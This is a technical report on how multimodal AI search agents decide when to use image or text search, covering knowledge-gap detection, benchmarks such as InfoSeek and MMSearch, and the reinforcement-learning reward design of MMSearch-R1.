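# How multimodal models decide when and how to search: knowledge gaps, image and text queries, and why searches fail

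## The task, the search tools and the search loop

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Its knowledge comes from training data, which excludes anything after a certain date, such as a photograph from last week's news, and contains little about rare subjects, such as a village church or an obscure beetle. Search is the usual way to fill these gaps. A search agent is a model that can call search tools over several turns before it answers, and a multimodal search agent can use either text or an image as the query. Researchers mostly study these agents through visual question answering, where the model receives one image and one question about it and must return a short factual answer that a grader can mark right or wrong.

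*MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a photograph of an aircraft and the question "Who designed this aircraft?" The aircraft is a Supermarine Spitfire, and R. J. Mitchell designed it.

### Two gaps in one question

To answer the aircraft question, the model has to recognize the aircraft in the photograph as a Spitfire and know who designed the Spitfire. It can fail at either step. A visual gap exists when the model cannot identify the entity in the image, meaning the particular person, place, product, species or object the question is about. A factual gap exists when the model can identify the entity but doesn't know the fact asked for. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "visual knowledge" and "textual knowledge".

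The division goes back at least to *AVIS* (Hu, Iscen and colleagues, 2023), an early search agent that split every question before doing anything else. It split "How long can their horns grow?" into a visual sub-question, "which animals are shown?", and a knowledge sub-question, "How long can #'s horns grow?", where # stands for the answer to the visual one. The aircraft question splits the same way, into "which aircraft is shown?" and "who designed #?". An agent can't run a text search for the knowledge sub-question until it has answered the visual one. Some questions, such as "What type of sandwich is this?", have no knowledge sub-question, because identifying the object answers them.

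Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy depends on identifying the entity in an image in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* They built InfoSeek, a dataset of questions about specific entities, and tested a two-stage system on it. One model identified the entity, then a second model read Wikipedia articles and extracted the answer. The first model named the right entity only 22.2% of the time, and the system answered 18.2% of the human-written questions correctly. When Chen and colleagues gave the second model the correct entity every time, accuracy rose to 45.6%. The system therefore lost more than half of its potential accuracy to identification errors, but most of its answers were wrong even with the correct entity. The second model was small by later standards (660 million parameters), so the exact figures are dated.

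The split has exceptions. PaLI-17B, a multimodal model that answered without access to Wikipedia, beat the two-stage systems on the entities with the fewest Wikipedia visitors, particularly on geography. A model can often tell from the scenery which continent a building is on without knowing which building it is, so a question like that may not need a search to identify the building.

### What each tool takes in and returns

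Image search takes a picture as the query. In MMSearch-R1, the tool submits the original photograph to a web search service and returns the thumbnails and titles of up to five visually matching pages, but none of the pages' text. For the Spitfire photograph, one title reads "Supermarine Spitfire" and another "PR MK II", a variant designation that helps only a reader who already suspects the answer. These results are enough to close the visual gap by identifying the aircraft, but image search will rarely close the factual gap, because Mitchell's name would have to appear in a page title.

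For a text search, the agent writes a query such as "Who designed the Supermarine Spitfire", and the search service returns the addresses of five pages. A second program fetches each page and converts it to text. A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the first 30,000 characters and writes a summary of at most five sentences, with instructions to keep anything that helps with the user's question. The agent sees only the five summaries, not the pages. Each step can go wrong. Search rankings change from day to day, some sites block the program that fetches pages, and the summariser can invent things. During training, Wu and colleagues recorded no valid result in about 1% of text searches and 0.2% of image searches, and other searches failed partially.

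Page reading is a separate tool in some other agents. In *VSearcher* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), text search returns only a link, a title and a snippet for each of five pages. To read more, the agent calls a "visit" tool with a link and a statement of what it is looking for, and gets back a summary. Image search also returns links to the pages where the matching pictures appear, so an agent could go from a matching Spitfire photograph straight to its page and find the designer there, without a text search.

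Text-to-image search takes a text query and returns pictures. *Visual-Seeker* (June 2026), a search agent, has this tool alongside image search, text search, page visits and cropping. Text-to-image search suits an agent that already has a guess about what an image shows. For example, an agent that suspects a plane is a Spitfire can fetch pictures of Spitfires and compare the wings.

To crop an image, the agent supplies coordinates and gets back that part of it, effectively enlarged, with no outside information added. The agent can inspect the crop or send it to image search in place of the whole picture. This matters when the Spitfire is very small above a crowded airfield. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (September 2026) gives its agent this tool along with image search and text search. MMSearch-R1 has no crop tool and always submits the full image, which Wu and colleagues list among its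 limitations.

Papers name these tools differently. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) uses "image search" for searching for images with a text query, and "reverse image search" for searching with an image. MMSearch-R1 uses "image search" for searching with an image, and this report does the same.

### The open web and closed databases

The tools above query the live web. Many experiments use a closed image database instead, a fixed collection that the researchers assembled themselves, and search it by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a neural network computes from an image or a text. Training pushes the network to give similar items similar lists. Treating two lists as vectors u and v, the standard measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

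cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. To search, the system embeds the query photograph, computes its similarity to the stored entries and returns the few with the highest scores.

Systems differ in what they encode in the vector. Chen and colleagues embedded the image together with the question, compared the result with the pictures and titles of 100,000 Wikipedia entries, and kept the five closest. *M³-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that involve several entities, adds the embedding of each article's summary to the embedding of its picture and returns the ten closest entities. Some networks place images and text in one shared space, so a sentence can retrieve a picture. *ManuRAG* (2026), a question-answering system for manufacturing, uses such a network to find figures and tables.

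*MindWatcher* (2025) replaces open-web image search with its own database, citing errors in web image results for specialised subjects and the high price of calls to outside image search services during large-scale training. The database contains 50,000 entities with pictures checked by experts, and its reported precision is above 99%. However, it covers only eight categories (people, cars, plants, animals, logos, landmarks, fruit and vegetables, dishes), which do not include aircraft. A similarity search for the Spitfire photograph would still return something, because it ranks the entries even when none of them match. *CRAG-MM* (2025), a benchmark whose image search returns entity names by visual similarity, prompts the model to disregard any entity it cannot confidently match to the picture.

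Wu and colleagues object that closed collections rest on the unrealistic assumption that they contain the needed information. This objection seems right. A closed collection can make search look better than it is on the web, because every test question has a matching entry, but it can also make search look worse, because the web covers far more.

### The loop, and two ways of doing without it

An agent alternates reasoning with tool calls. In the Spitfire example, a full run of MMSearch-R1 takes three rounds. In the first, the model reads the photograph and the question, concludes that it cannot identify the aircraft, and calls image search. In the second, it reads the thumbnails and titles, identifies the aircraft as a Spitfire, and writes a text query to find the designer's name. In the third, it reads the summaries and answers "R. J. Mitchell". A model that can identify both the aircraft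 and its designer without searching can answer in the first round. If it can identify only the aircraft, it can skip image search and go straight to text search.

Zhang and colleagues write the full record of an attempt, the trajectory, as

H = (τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₙ, aₙ)

where τ is a piece of reasoning (a "thought"), a is an action and o is the observation that the tool sends back. Each thought and action depends on everything before it. The sequence ends on an action with no observation because the last action is the answer. This pattern is known as ReAct, after a prompting method from 2022.

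Designers cap the search loop at very different lengths. MMSearch-R1 allows three rounds and at most two searches, and image search is available only in the first round. An agent that starts with a text search based on a wrong guess therefore cannot use image search to check that guess. If the text search finds nothing useful, the model is prompted to stop and report that it cannot answer. *Making Every Tool Call Count* allows ten turns, and VSearcher allows thirty steps.

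Studies compare the loop with two simpler set-ups. In direct answering, the model sees the image and the question and replies from memory. A fixed pipeline runs the same searches for every question, whether or not the model needs them. The pipeline that Wu and colleagues use always runs an image search, has the model write a text query based on the results, runs that query, and then asks for an answer. For a model with both gaps, the pipeline and the loop run the same searches on the Spitfire question. If the model already has some of the knowledge, the loop can skip a search that the pipeline would still run.

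Across five benchmarks, the fixed pipeline raised the average score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 multimodal model, from 36.0% with direct answering to 62.1%. The average rose from 36.4% to 61.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, and from 21.9% to 51.6% for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary users' questions, because the question writers often picked questions that models get wrong. The figures also combine the effects of the two searches, so we can't tell whether the image search contributed anything.

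When GPT-4o chose its own searches in the loop, with instructions but no training, its accuracy was 55.8% and it used 65.2% of the searches it was allowed. Letting it choose saved about a third of the searches but lowered accuracy by six points. Wu and colleagues set out to improve this trade-off by training.

Comparisons of scores within one paper are much more informative than comparisons across papers. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with web tools on MMSearch, one of the same five benchmarks, and got 13.4%, while Wu and colleagues got 55.8% with their loop. The two studies used different tools, prompts and grading models.

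### From InfoSeek to trained search agents

InfoSeek appeared in February 2023 and AVIS in June. AVIS used Google's language model PaLM as both a planner, which picked the next tool and wrote its query, and a reasoner, which read the output and classed it as uninformative, informative or ready to serve as the answer. After an uninformative result, the planner went back and tried something else. To guide the planner, Hu and colleagues recorded ten people answering 644 visual questions with the same tools. They turned the recordings into worked examples and a graph of which actions may follow which.

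On InfoSeek questions about entities absent from the training data, AVIS scored 50.7%, against 36.1% for the same tools run in a fixed order. Hu and colleagues credit dynamic decision-making, but their appendix suggests that the gain came more from imitating people. Without the graph and the human examples, and with every tool available at every step, accuracy fell to 38.2%, barely above the fixed order. On OK-VQA, an older and easier dataset, the unguided planner scored 47.3% and the fixed order 47.9%. In 2023, then, a capable language model gained almost no accuracy from choosing its own tools without guidance.

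*MMSearch* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) returns to a fixed sequence of stages. Its pipeline, which works with any multimodal model, rewrites the question as a search query (using a Google Lens result if there is an image), picks the most promising of the returned websites, and summarises an answer from that site. GPT-4o performed best in this pipeline and beat Perplexity Pro, a commercial search product. In the error analysis, models of the time were poor at writing the query and choosing the site.

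Researchers then began training models to search. In June 2025 Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) released the first version of MMSearch-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on the live web to search only when it needed to. VSearcher, which followed in March 2026, was trained first to imitate successful trajectories from Gemini 3 Pro and then with reinforcement learning. *Visual-Seeker* was trained by imitation alone.

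### The benchmarks

Most of the measurements in this field come from seven benchmarks. In the table, the paired percentages are GPT-4o's accuracy, first with direct answering and then with the fixed pipeline. Wu and colleagues measured these in 2025 on a sample of 2,000 InfoSeek questions, the English part of SimpleVQA, and the MMSearch questions that come with images.

| Benchmark | What it asks | How far it needs search |
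|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA (2019) | About 14,000 questions on common-sense and general knowledge | Little: average adults can answer 70.8% without a search engine |
| InfoSeek (2023) | Facts about a specific entity, such as a building's year of construction; 8,900 human-written questions and 1.35 million generated ones | Heavily for people (4.4% without a search engine), less for models: 42.7% → 59.1% |
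| MMSearch (2024) | 300 questions, 171 with images, on news from May to August 2024 and on rare knowledge | Most of all for GPT-4o: 22.2% → 62.5% |
| SimpleVQA (2025) | 2,025 short factual questions on entities and events, 1,013 in English | Moderately: 46.6% → 63.4% |
| LiveVQA (2025) | 3,602 questions from news sites, some needing several steps | Heavily: 26.9% → 59.6% |
| FVQA-test (2025) | 1,800 questions, some on naming what is shown and some on facts about it | Moderately: 41.7% → 66.0% |
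| MMSearch-Plus (2025) | Questions for agents that browse the web and track where evidence comes from | Built to test search itself |

FVQA-test takes a third of its questions from InfoSeek, with fresh answers, so good results on both are not independent successes. It is unrelated to the 2016 dataset called FVQA. Jiang and colleagues chose news events from after May 2024 because no model they tested could have seen them in training. A model trained on later data may remember the answers, so they planned to replace the news questions.

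The InfoSeek row is the exception in the table. Adults could answer 4.4% of its questions unaided, but GPT-4o answered 42.7% of a sample from memory. Whether a question is search-required or search-free therefore depends on the model, and a label that was right for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 2025 may be wrong for a later model.

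## How to tell what a model does not know about an image

To skip needless searches, an agent needs a way to estimate whether it can already answer the question. This is hard because a model has no index of what it learned in training and writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Researchers infer what a model doesn't know either from its behaviour, by checking whether it answers correctly without help, or from the numbers inside the network as it processes the question. Checking behaviour requires a reference answer, which users' questions don't come with. Most methods therefore start by labelling a large set of benchmark questions, which do have reference answers, and then train a model to predict the label for new questions.

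### Repeated sampling

A single attempt is weak evidence, since models choose their words partly at random and may get a question right once and wrong the next time. In *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 answers from Qwen-VL-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, to each of about 340,000 questions from five datasets. A second language model, Qwen-Max, scored each answer against the reference answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). A question's score s is the mean of its 30 ratings. The average score was 1.82 for InfoSeek questions and 4.27 for VQAv2 questions, which mostly concern what is visible in the picture.

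The score measures correctness, not agreement among the answers. If the model mistakes the Spitfire for a Hawker Hurricane 30 times and names the Hurricane's designer each time, s is still 1 even though the answers all agree.

Sampling 30 answers to a user's question would use more resources than the search it might save. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the result from the image and question alone, which takes one extra pass. Their "hard" detector outputs true (search) if it predicts that s falls below a threshold, and false otherwise. Their "soft" detector predicts 6 − s, so 5 means a strong need for search, and users can change the threshold without retraining. The test set contained 600 questions, only some of which called for search.

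| How Qwen-VL-7B-Chat decided to search | Questions searched | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 34.4 |
| Always | 100% | 38.6 |
| By prompting the model to decide | 12.7% | 35.0 |
| Hard detector | 76.8% | 39.6 |
| Soft detector | 49.3% | 39.9 |

The soft detector skipped half the searches and scored slightly higher than searching every time, though it scored slightly lower on a second measure, word overlap with the reference answer (31.0 against 32.4). But many of the skipped searches were on tasks where nobody would search. On NoCaps, a set of image-captioning tasks, the soft detector was right never to search, because search results cut the score from 50.1 to 30.4.

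The detector did much worse within a set of similar questions. Life VQA consists of everyday questions that models tend to get wrong. Searching for all of them raised the score from 30.0 to 40.7. The soft detector searched for 61.7% of them and scored 36.8, while searching for a random 61.7% would score about 30.0 + 0.617 × 10.7 = 36.6. On another set, which covers subjects such as animals, plants and buildings, the detector searched for 67.8% of the questions and gained nothing over never searching. The detector seems to have learned which types of question need search, but rather little about which facts Qwen-VL-7B-Chat has.

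This affects how to interpret the surprising finding that one model's knowledge boundary can stand in for another's. When the hard version of the detector trained on Qwen-VL-7B-Chat decided when GPT-4o should search, GPT-4o scored 54.1 on the mixed set, against 52.9 when it always searched and 51.4 when it never did. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge gaps that all the models share, such as recent news. Shared gaps are surely part of the explanation, but a detector of question types would transfer just as well. The researchers also trained a detector on people's judgements of whether search would help, without sampling from any model. With that detector, GPT-4o scored 55.3 and searched on only 38.3% of questions.

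The method also depends on the model it starts from. When the whole procedure was repeated with DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat, using either detector gave lower accuracy on the mixed set than always searching. Always searching scored 45.4, the soft detector 42.5 and the hard detector 39.4. Neither detector indicates whether the agent should search with the image or with text.

### Labels from eight attempts

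Two groups that train search agents label each question using only eight rollouts, or complete attempts. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 6,549 questions generated from news sites and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each one eight times without tools. They labelled a question tool-free if any attempt succeeded and tool-required if all eight failed. Of the questions, 34.49% were tool-free. They later used the labels in the agent's training reward.

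Wu and colleagues labeled the questions for MMSearch-R1 differently. They first trained a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model to search, using all the questions they had collected, and then ran it eight times on each question, letting it choose whether to search. If a run answered correctly without searching, they labeled the question search-free. If correct answers came only with image search, only with text search, or only with both, they gave the question the matching label. They discarded questions that the model never answered correctly. The final training set had about 3,400 search-required and 1,600 search-free questions.

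These labels are more informative than Yan's because they show which search helped. But they don't distinguish questions the model can't answer without searching from questions where it searches out of habit. If the trained model always searches when it sees an aircraft, the Spitfire question is labelled search-required even if the model could have named R. J. Mitchell from memory. Discarding the unsolved questions removes some faulty ones, but it also removes every gap that search failed to close, so search succeeds more often in the training set than it does on the web. Yan and colleagues avoid confusing habit with inability by withholding the tools, but they can't tell whether a search would have solved any question they label tool-required.

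Eight attempts also leave a good deal to luck. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt. The probability that it fails all eight is

(1 − p)⁸

If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The question therefore has a 43% chance of being labelled tool-required and a 57% chance of being labelled tool-free. If the model is right 30% of the time, the chance of a tool-required label falls to about 6%. Making thirty attempts instead of eight would reduce that chance to 4% even for the question it gets right 10% of the time, because one success is enough for a tool-free label. Tool-free is the more harmful label for this question, since an agent that answers it once, without searching, will be wrong nine times in ten. Guessing can also produce tool-free labels. If a model picks at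 random among five plausible countries, the question will be labelled tool-free 83% of the time.

Yan and colleagues audited 200 randomly chosen tool-required questions by hand, with GPT-4o as a second check, and found that 78.5% needed outside facts. In the rest, the model had the knowledge but reasoned badly. If the same rate holds for all of the roughly 4,290 tool-required questions, about 920 are mislabeled. They argue that this does little damage, since a search can still correct the model's reasoning. That is reasonable for improving accuracy, but less so for teaching the model where its knowledge ends. The audit did not cover the tool-free labels, where the calculation above suggests a problem too.

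### Classifiers on internal states

Each layer of a model turns every input token (a word, part of a word, or patch of the image) into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict from these numbers whether the model will answer correctly. Researchers need labelled examples to train the probe, but it can then run on questions that have no reference answer.

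In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on text-only models. They had six models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B, attempt 900 tasks without tools, and labelled each task by whether the model succeeded. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher score than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

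The probe also worked better than asking the model whether it could solve a task unaided. Sun and colleagues used each signal to steer Qwen3-4B towards answering directly or calling a tool. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's self-assessment.

They conclude from this that models "already know" when they need a tool and fail to act on it. The benchmark makes that conclusion too easy to reach, because its hard knowledge questions concern invented people, places and events. These cannot be in any training data, and a name the model has never encountered is easier to spot than a missing fact about a real one. When Sun and colleagues applied the same probe to six ordinary question sets, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. Retraining it on each set gave 0.64 to 0.84. The signal is usable but much weaker than the headline figure suggests.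 Text-only results also do not necessarily carry over to images, because a model can read an unfamiliar name in the question but may mistake an unfamiliar aircraft for a familiar one.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, built a classifier for image questions. Its inputs are hidden states from two runs of the model, one with the original photograph and question and one that adds a screenshot of image search results. From each run it takes a text state and an average of the image states. It then predicts one of four outcomes:

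- the model is wrong with or without the search results
- the results turn a wrong answer into a right one
- the results turn a right answer into a wrong one
- the model is right with or without them.

A cautious policy uses the search results only when the classifier predicts they will fix a wrong answer, while a liberal policy uses them unless the classifier predicts they will do harm. The cautious policy worked better on the common-sense questions of OK-VQA, and the liberal one on the entity questions of InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA.

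With Idefics2-8B, a 2024 open model, the classifier raised InfoSeek accuracy to 20.3%, from 17.2% with search results always included and 14.2% without them. With Qwen2-VL-7B, it gained only 0.6 points over always including them. Asking the models to rate their own answers worked less well. Using those ratings to decide when to include search results gave lower accuracy than always including them, for each of three models on each of three datasets. With Idefics2 on InfoSeek, accuracy fell to 19.3% when the classifier used only the text hidden states and to 17.9% when it used only the image hidden states.

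The classifier can decide only after the search has run, so the method can protect an answer from bad search results but saves no searches. It also measures the usefulness of one particular set of results more than the model's knowledge.

### Training a model to say it does not know

Researchers can also train the model itself to refuse, without a separate detector. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 open model. They filtered InfoSeek for clear images and precise answers, sampled ten answers from the model per question, and counted a question as known if at least seven were correct. They then built preference pairs that ranked the correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above the model's most confident wrong answer for unknown ones.

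The seven-in-ten rule and the eight-attempt rule separate known from unknown questions at very different points. The table gives the probability that a question counts as known under each rule, calculated from the chance that one attempt is correct.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Yan and colleagues: at least 1 of 8 | Song and colleagues: at least 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | under 0.1% |
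| 30% | 94% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 17% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A question that the model answers correctly half the time almost certainly counts as known under the looser rule and probably counts as unknown under the stricter one. The stricter rule seems closer to what "knowing" should mean for an agent that gets one try, but it will make the agent search for some things it could have worked out.

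Song and colleagues measured success by a truthful rate, the share of all questions that the model either answers correctly or, if they are unknown, refuses. Their test set had 60% known and 40% unknown questions. Without further training, the 7-billion-parameter model had a truthful rate of 57.9% (45.5% correct answers and 12.4% correct refusals) when given two worked examples and an instruction to admit ignorance. The best training method raised the rate to 67.3%. Correct refusals roughly doubled to 24.5%, while correct answers fell slightly to 42.8%. The trained model still failed to refuse about two-fifths of the unknown questions.

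Plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses brought correct refusals to 36.8%, nearly all of the unknown questions, but correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A mistaken refusal might only lead a search agent to run an unnecessary search, but an assistant with no search tool would leave the user without an answer it could have given.

Song and colleagues measured how probable the phrase "I don't know" was for each type of question, to see whether training had taught the model about its own knowledge or just a habit of refusing. The phrase's average log-probability per token rose from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. They take the gap between the two as proof that the model had learned the limits of its knowledge. But a smaller gap existed before training, and most of the change is a general shift towards refusing, so the result is better described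 as a mix of self-knowledge and habit.

### When the model knows the fact but cannot reach it

A model can recognise the entity in a picture, have the fact needed to answer a question about it in memory, and still answer wrongly. Researchers find these cases by asking the same question twice, once naming the entity ("Who designed the Supermarine Spitfire?") and once showing it only in a picture ("Who designed this aircraft?").

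Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, ran this comparison on seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families. They kept a question only if the model could identify the pictured entity and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. The models averaged 84.70% accuracy when the question named the entity and 42.05% when it showed only a picture. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the model had already answered each one correctly with the name supplied. Still, a model that reliably connected pictures to facts would have scored about the same in both cases.

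Later models have much less of this problem. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 multimodal models answering from pictures with text-only counterparts answering from names, and again discarded pictures that the model misidentified. Eleven of the 14 did worse than their counterparts. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19% from pictures, against 30% from names. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o (73% against 77%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (63% against 66%), and the two Gemma 3 models showed no difference.

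Venhoff and colleagues trace the failure to timing. When the name is in the text, early layers of the network retrieve facts about it. When the LLaVA models are given a picture, they identify the entity only in the middle-to-late layers, after the layers that retrieve facts. Copying early-layer outputs from the text-only model into the LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied into random positions. An easier remedy is to have the model reason in writing before it answers, which puts the name into the text. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 28% to 43%, and brought GPT-4o's to 79% with both pictures and names.

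An agent in this position only needs to write down "Supermarine Spitfire" and try the question again, without an image or text search. Search agents usually reason before they act, so this problem probably affects them little, but a label based on direct answers would misclassify it as a missing fact.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, turned the comparison into a series of tests that assigned a cause to each failure. They ran it on four open models, the newest of which was Qwen3-VL-8B. They first asked the model whether the picture showed the named entity, then repeated the question with three wrong names from the same category. A model passed if it answered yes to the right name and no to the others. If it failed, the entity was unknown to it. If it passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the entity's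 name included. A correct answer then meant that the model had the fact but could not recall it from the picture, and a wrong answer meant that it did not have the fact.

The recognition test is fairly lenient. The wrong names are chosen at random, so a picture of a moth might come with the names of three unrelated insects, and recognizing the correct name is easier than producing it. Some models that pass would therefore still need an image search to name the subject of an image.

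Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each result before the model answers. Hidden states from the image best predicted recognition, while states from the end of the prompt were better for predicting whether the answer would be right. It remained difficult to distinguish facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but couldn't recall.

### Confident misidentification

In one of Vo's examples, a model is given a photograph of Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, and places the palace in Beijing. Asked whether this is Mukden Palace, the model replies that it is the Forbidden City. It has a visual gap, but it has no trouble continuing after the misidentification because it knows a great deal about the Forbidden City.

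Misidentification is the hardest gap to detect without the correct answer. Repeated samples may agree with one another, and a detector such as the one by Chen, Wang and colleagues, a fine-tuned copy of the model, may well make the same mistake. Training a model to refuse questions about unfamiliar subjects doesn't help when it mistakes the subject for a familiar one. The probes by Ashok and colleagues flag unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy, but they were trained on questions where the model had already identified the entity correctly. The classifier by Du and colleagues is more likely to catch the error because its input includes search results. The labelling methods catch it by comparing answers with a reference, but a tool-required label from Yan's procedure doesn't show that the model misidentified the subject.

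Misidentification is also common in recent models. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that reason at length before answering: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The test had 1,257 questions that refer to an entity only through its picture. On average, the models had mistaken the entity for another in 76.3% of their wrong answers, and they corrected 84.9% of those answers once the question named the entity. So in about two-thirds of all errors, the model knew the fact and only failed to identify the entity. These are fairly small open models, and the mix of errors may be different in the strongest models of December 2026.

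Often the model could have recognised the entity, too. Min and colleagues took failed attempts at questions that a model got right in one to seven of eight samples, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning just before the model named its first wrong candidate. A sentence giving a distinctive visual detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. When the sentence was inserted after the model had named the wrong candidate, the detail still added 7.2 points, but the general description made no real difference.

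The eight-attempt rule would classify every question in that experiment as tool-free, because at least one attempt at each succeeded. But an agent that happened to miss the keys would name the wrong saint, and nothing would prompt it to search.

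## Training a model to search only when it needs to

The methods so far measure what a model knows and then act on the measurement. Reinforcement learning skips the measurement. The model attempts questions with search tools available, a program scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In principle, the model can learn which questions it answers correctly without searching, but what it learns depends on the scoring. If only correct answers count, the model isn't penalised for unnecessary searches and soon searches for almost everything. Penalising every search, however, may make the model skip searches it needs.

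### How GRPO scores an attempt

Wu and colleagues trained MMSearch-R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. For each question the model produces a group of rollouts, eight in their case, and each rollout i earns a reward rᵢ. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in that group. The update makes every token the model wrote in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight rollouts name the Spitfire's designer correctly and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

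An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead, which saves a lot of computation. It keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can shift a token's probability, and it adds a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Wu and colleagues also leave the text of search results out of the update, so the model doesn't learn to imitate web pages.

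GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if a useless image search precedes a useful text search and the answer is right, it reinforces both searches equally. If all eight rollouts for a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, which is why Wu and colleagues discarded questions that the model never answered correctly.

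### The MMSearch-R1 reward

The reward combines accuracy, search and format:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy × search factor + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The search factor is 0.9 if the rollout used one or more searches and 1 if it used none. Format is 1 if the model followed the required layout, for instance by reasoning before each action and taking one action per turn. In the correct format, a right answer without search gets 1.0, a right answer with search gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91, and a wrong answer gets 0.1.

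The two published versions give conflicting reward formulas. The 2025 version gives the search factor as 0.1, which would cut the reward for a right answer with search to 0.19. The 2026 version by Wu and colleagues gives 0.9, but its formula swaps the two weights, so that nine-tenths of the reward would depend on format. The ablations in the later version confirm a search factor of 0.9 and a format weight of 0.1, which make the reward for a right answer with search 0.91.

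A model that maximised its expected reward would follow a simple rule. Let p₀ be its chance of answering a question correctly from memory and p₁ its chance with search. The format term is the same either way, so search pays when

0.9 × p₁ > p₀

If the model answers correctly from memory 30% of the time, searching increases its expected reward only if it raises accuracy above 33.3%. If the model is right 60% of the time, the threshold is 66.7%. Above 90%, searching cannot increase the expected reward. Up to that point, the required gain is at most ten percentage points, so in theory the penalty is mild and discourages only searches with little benefit.

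### What the training achieved

The table compares MMSearch-R1 with the untrained model it started from and with a larger model from the same family. Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks. The search ratio is the number of searches as a percentage of the maximum allowed, which is two per question.

| Model and set-up | Accuracy | Search ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choosing its own searches by prompt | 43.1% | 51.9% |
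| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fixed pipeline | 51.6% | 100% |
| MMSearch-R1-7B | 54.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, fixed pipeline | 55.1% | 100% |

MMSearch-R1 beat the fixed pipeline of the same size by three points with about a third fewer searches, and nearly matched a model four times larger. Five repeated evaluations gave standard deviations of about 0.3 points, so the three-point gap isn't testing noise, though all five used the same trained model. After training, the model searched more than its prompted, untrained version, which had been skipping searches it needed.

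The search ratio was also sensibly higher on MMSearch, which covers recent news and rare knowledge, than on SimpleVQA (88.5% versus 42.5%). But the ratio understates how many questions involved a search. On FVQA-test it was 66.8%, while the agent averaged 0.73 image searches and 0.60 text searches per question. Since the agent can run only one image search per question, it must have searched on at least 73% of them.

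The comparison with the pipeline overstates the benefit of selective search, however, because the same training also taught the model to write better text queries and make better use of the results. When Wu and colleagues ran the trained model through the fixed pipeline, with both searches on every question, it outscored the untrained model by more than six points, which puts its score at roughly 58%. It scored 54.6% when it chose when to search. Skipping a third of the searches therefore lowered its score by about three points, but the other improvements more than made up for the loss.

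The time per answer fell less than the number of searches did. On FVQA-test, the model took 16.2 seconds per answer on average, compared with 19.8 for the pipeline. It spent 35% less time searching, but wrote about 162 tokens per question instead of 16 because it reasoned about whether to search. Total token use hardly changed.

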